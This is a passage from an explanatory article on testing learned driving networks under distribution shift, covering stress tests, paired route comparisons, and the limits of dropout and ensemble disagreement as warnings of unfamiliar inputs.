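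Altered images take less effort to produce than new recordings, but they help only if they break the misleading association. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe image alteration as a way to remove features, which works when it removes the misleading ones. Changing the brightness of every frame would not break the association between the cones and the sign. The tools released with *Fail2Drive* can remove either the cones or the sign, and the rule-based expert can then drive the altered scene to provide the correct actions. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not train any networks on such recordings, so they don't show how much this would improve driving.

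### Validation on deliberately shifted conditions

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a network's behaviour on inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness. An engineer can measure error separately for groups such as night and day, measure average error on a shifted set such as a new city, or change one thing in an example and see how the output changes. The last method is the most useful for finding the cause of an error. In *Fail2Drive*, this method revealed that one network needed the sign and another needed the cones, which a lower average score would not have shown.

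Paired tests also need fewer routes for the same precision. A network might succeed on 80% of familiar routes and 60% of changed ones, with 100 routes in each set. The standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points if the two sets are unrelated, and about 4.5 points if the routes are paired and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. Matching the paired precision with unrelated routes would take roughly twice as many.

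Testing on more routes does not make up for testing too few kinds of change. Even if the 17 classes in *Fail2Drive* were an independent random sample of all the changes a car might meet, the hold-out bound for validation data would only guarantee, at 95% confidence, that a network's average failure rate on them was within 0.33 of its true rate. The researchers chose the classes rather than sampling them at random, so even this wide margin is optimistic.

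If an engineer uses shifted scenes to choose a checkpoint or a dropout rate, the final test needs different kinds of shift. For example, the engineer could choose between checkpoints using scenes with animals and oddly parked cars, and keep scenes with blocked roads for the final test. *Fail2Drive* reserves its scenarios for testing, so engineers who want to tune on shifted scenes have to build their own.

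### Dropout as a warning while driving

No set of tests can cover every situation, so it would help to detect unfamiliar inputs while the car drives. One method is to leave dropout on and run each frame through the network perhaps 20 times, dropping different units each time. The computer uses the average output as the action and treats a wide spread as a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. Gal and Ghahramani gave this method a theoretical basis in 2016 by interpreting dropout as an approximate way of averaging over many plausible settings of the weights.

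In the linear example, the warning can fail when the driver needs it. The table shows what happens when the sign disappears, with the spread calculated from the earlier variance formula at a keep probability of 0.5.

| Weights | Average, both cues | Spread, both cues | Average, cones only | Spread, cones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
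| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The spread between runs is smaller in the unfamiliar scene for all three pairs of weights. The model that relies entirely on the sign drives straight at the cones with no spread, because its only input is zero in every run. The spread doesn't depend on how often a scene occurred in training. With weights of (0.5, 0.5) and both cues present, it is 0.71 whether the recordings contain ten such sites or a million.

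Deeper networks may behave better, and the spread of their predictions can rise on unfamiliar images, but the example shows that the method does not guarantee this. Zhang and Bottou note that dropout and groups of separately trained networks can have similar error rates on familiar data but differ sharply in how well they estimate uncertainty.

Disagreement between separately trained networks can indicate unfamiliar images, but it misses many errors. D'Amour and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks trained with different seeds. The networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from 113 classes, and on 50.9% of photographs showing objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings. Average accuracy on the unusual photographs was 25.9%, so even if both networks were correct on the same images, they must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23% of the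 images. Disagreement would therefore have given no warning of at least three in ten of a network's errors.

A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. At 10 frames a second, a threshold that only 0.1% of ordinary frames exceed would still be crossed 36 times an hour. Requiring several frames in a row to exceed it reduces false alarms but delays the response. Running the whole network 20 times per frame also takes about 20 times as much computing as running it once, unless dropout acts only in the last layers and the earlier layers' results can be reused.

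The car also needs a safe response to a warning. In *Fail2Drive*, networks in unfamiliar scenes tended to continue along the lane instead of slowing down or waiting. An engineer would have to provide a separate fallback, such as a program that brakes gently and hands control to a person, and test how it behaves when the warning comes late or the motorway is busy.
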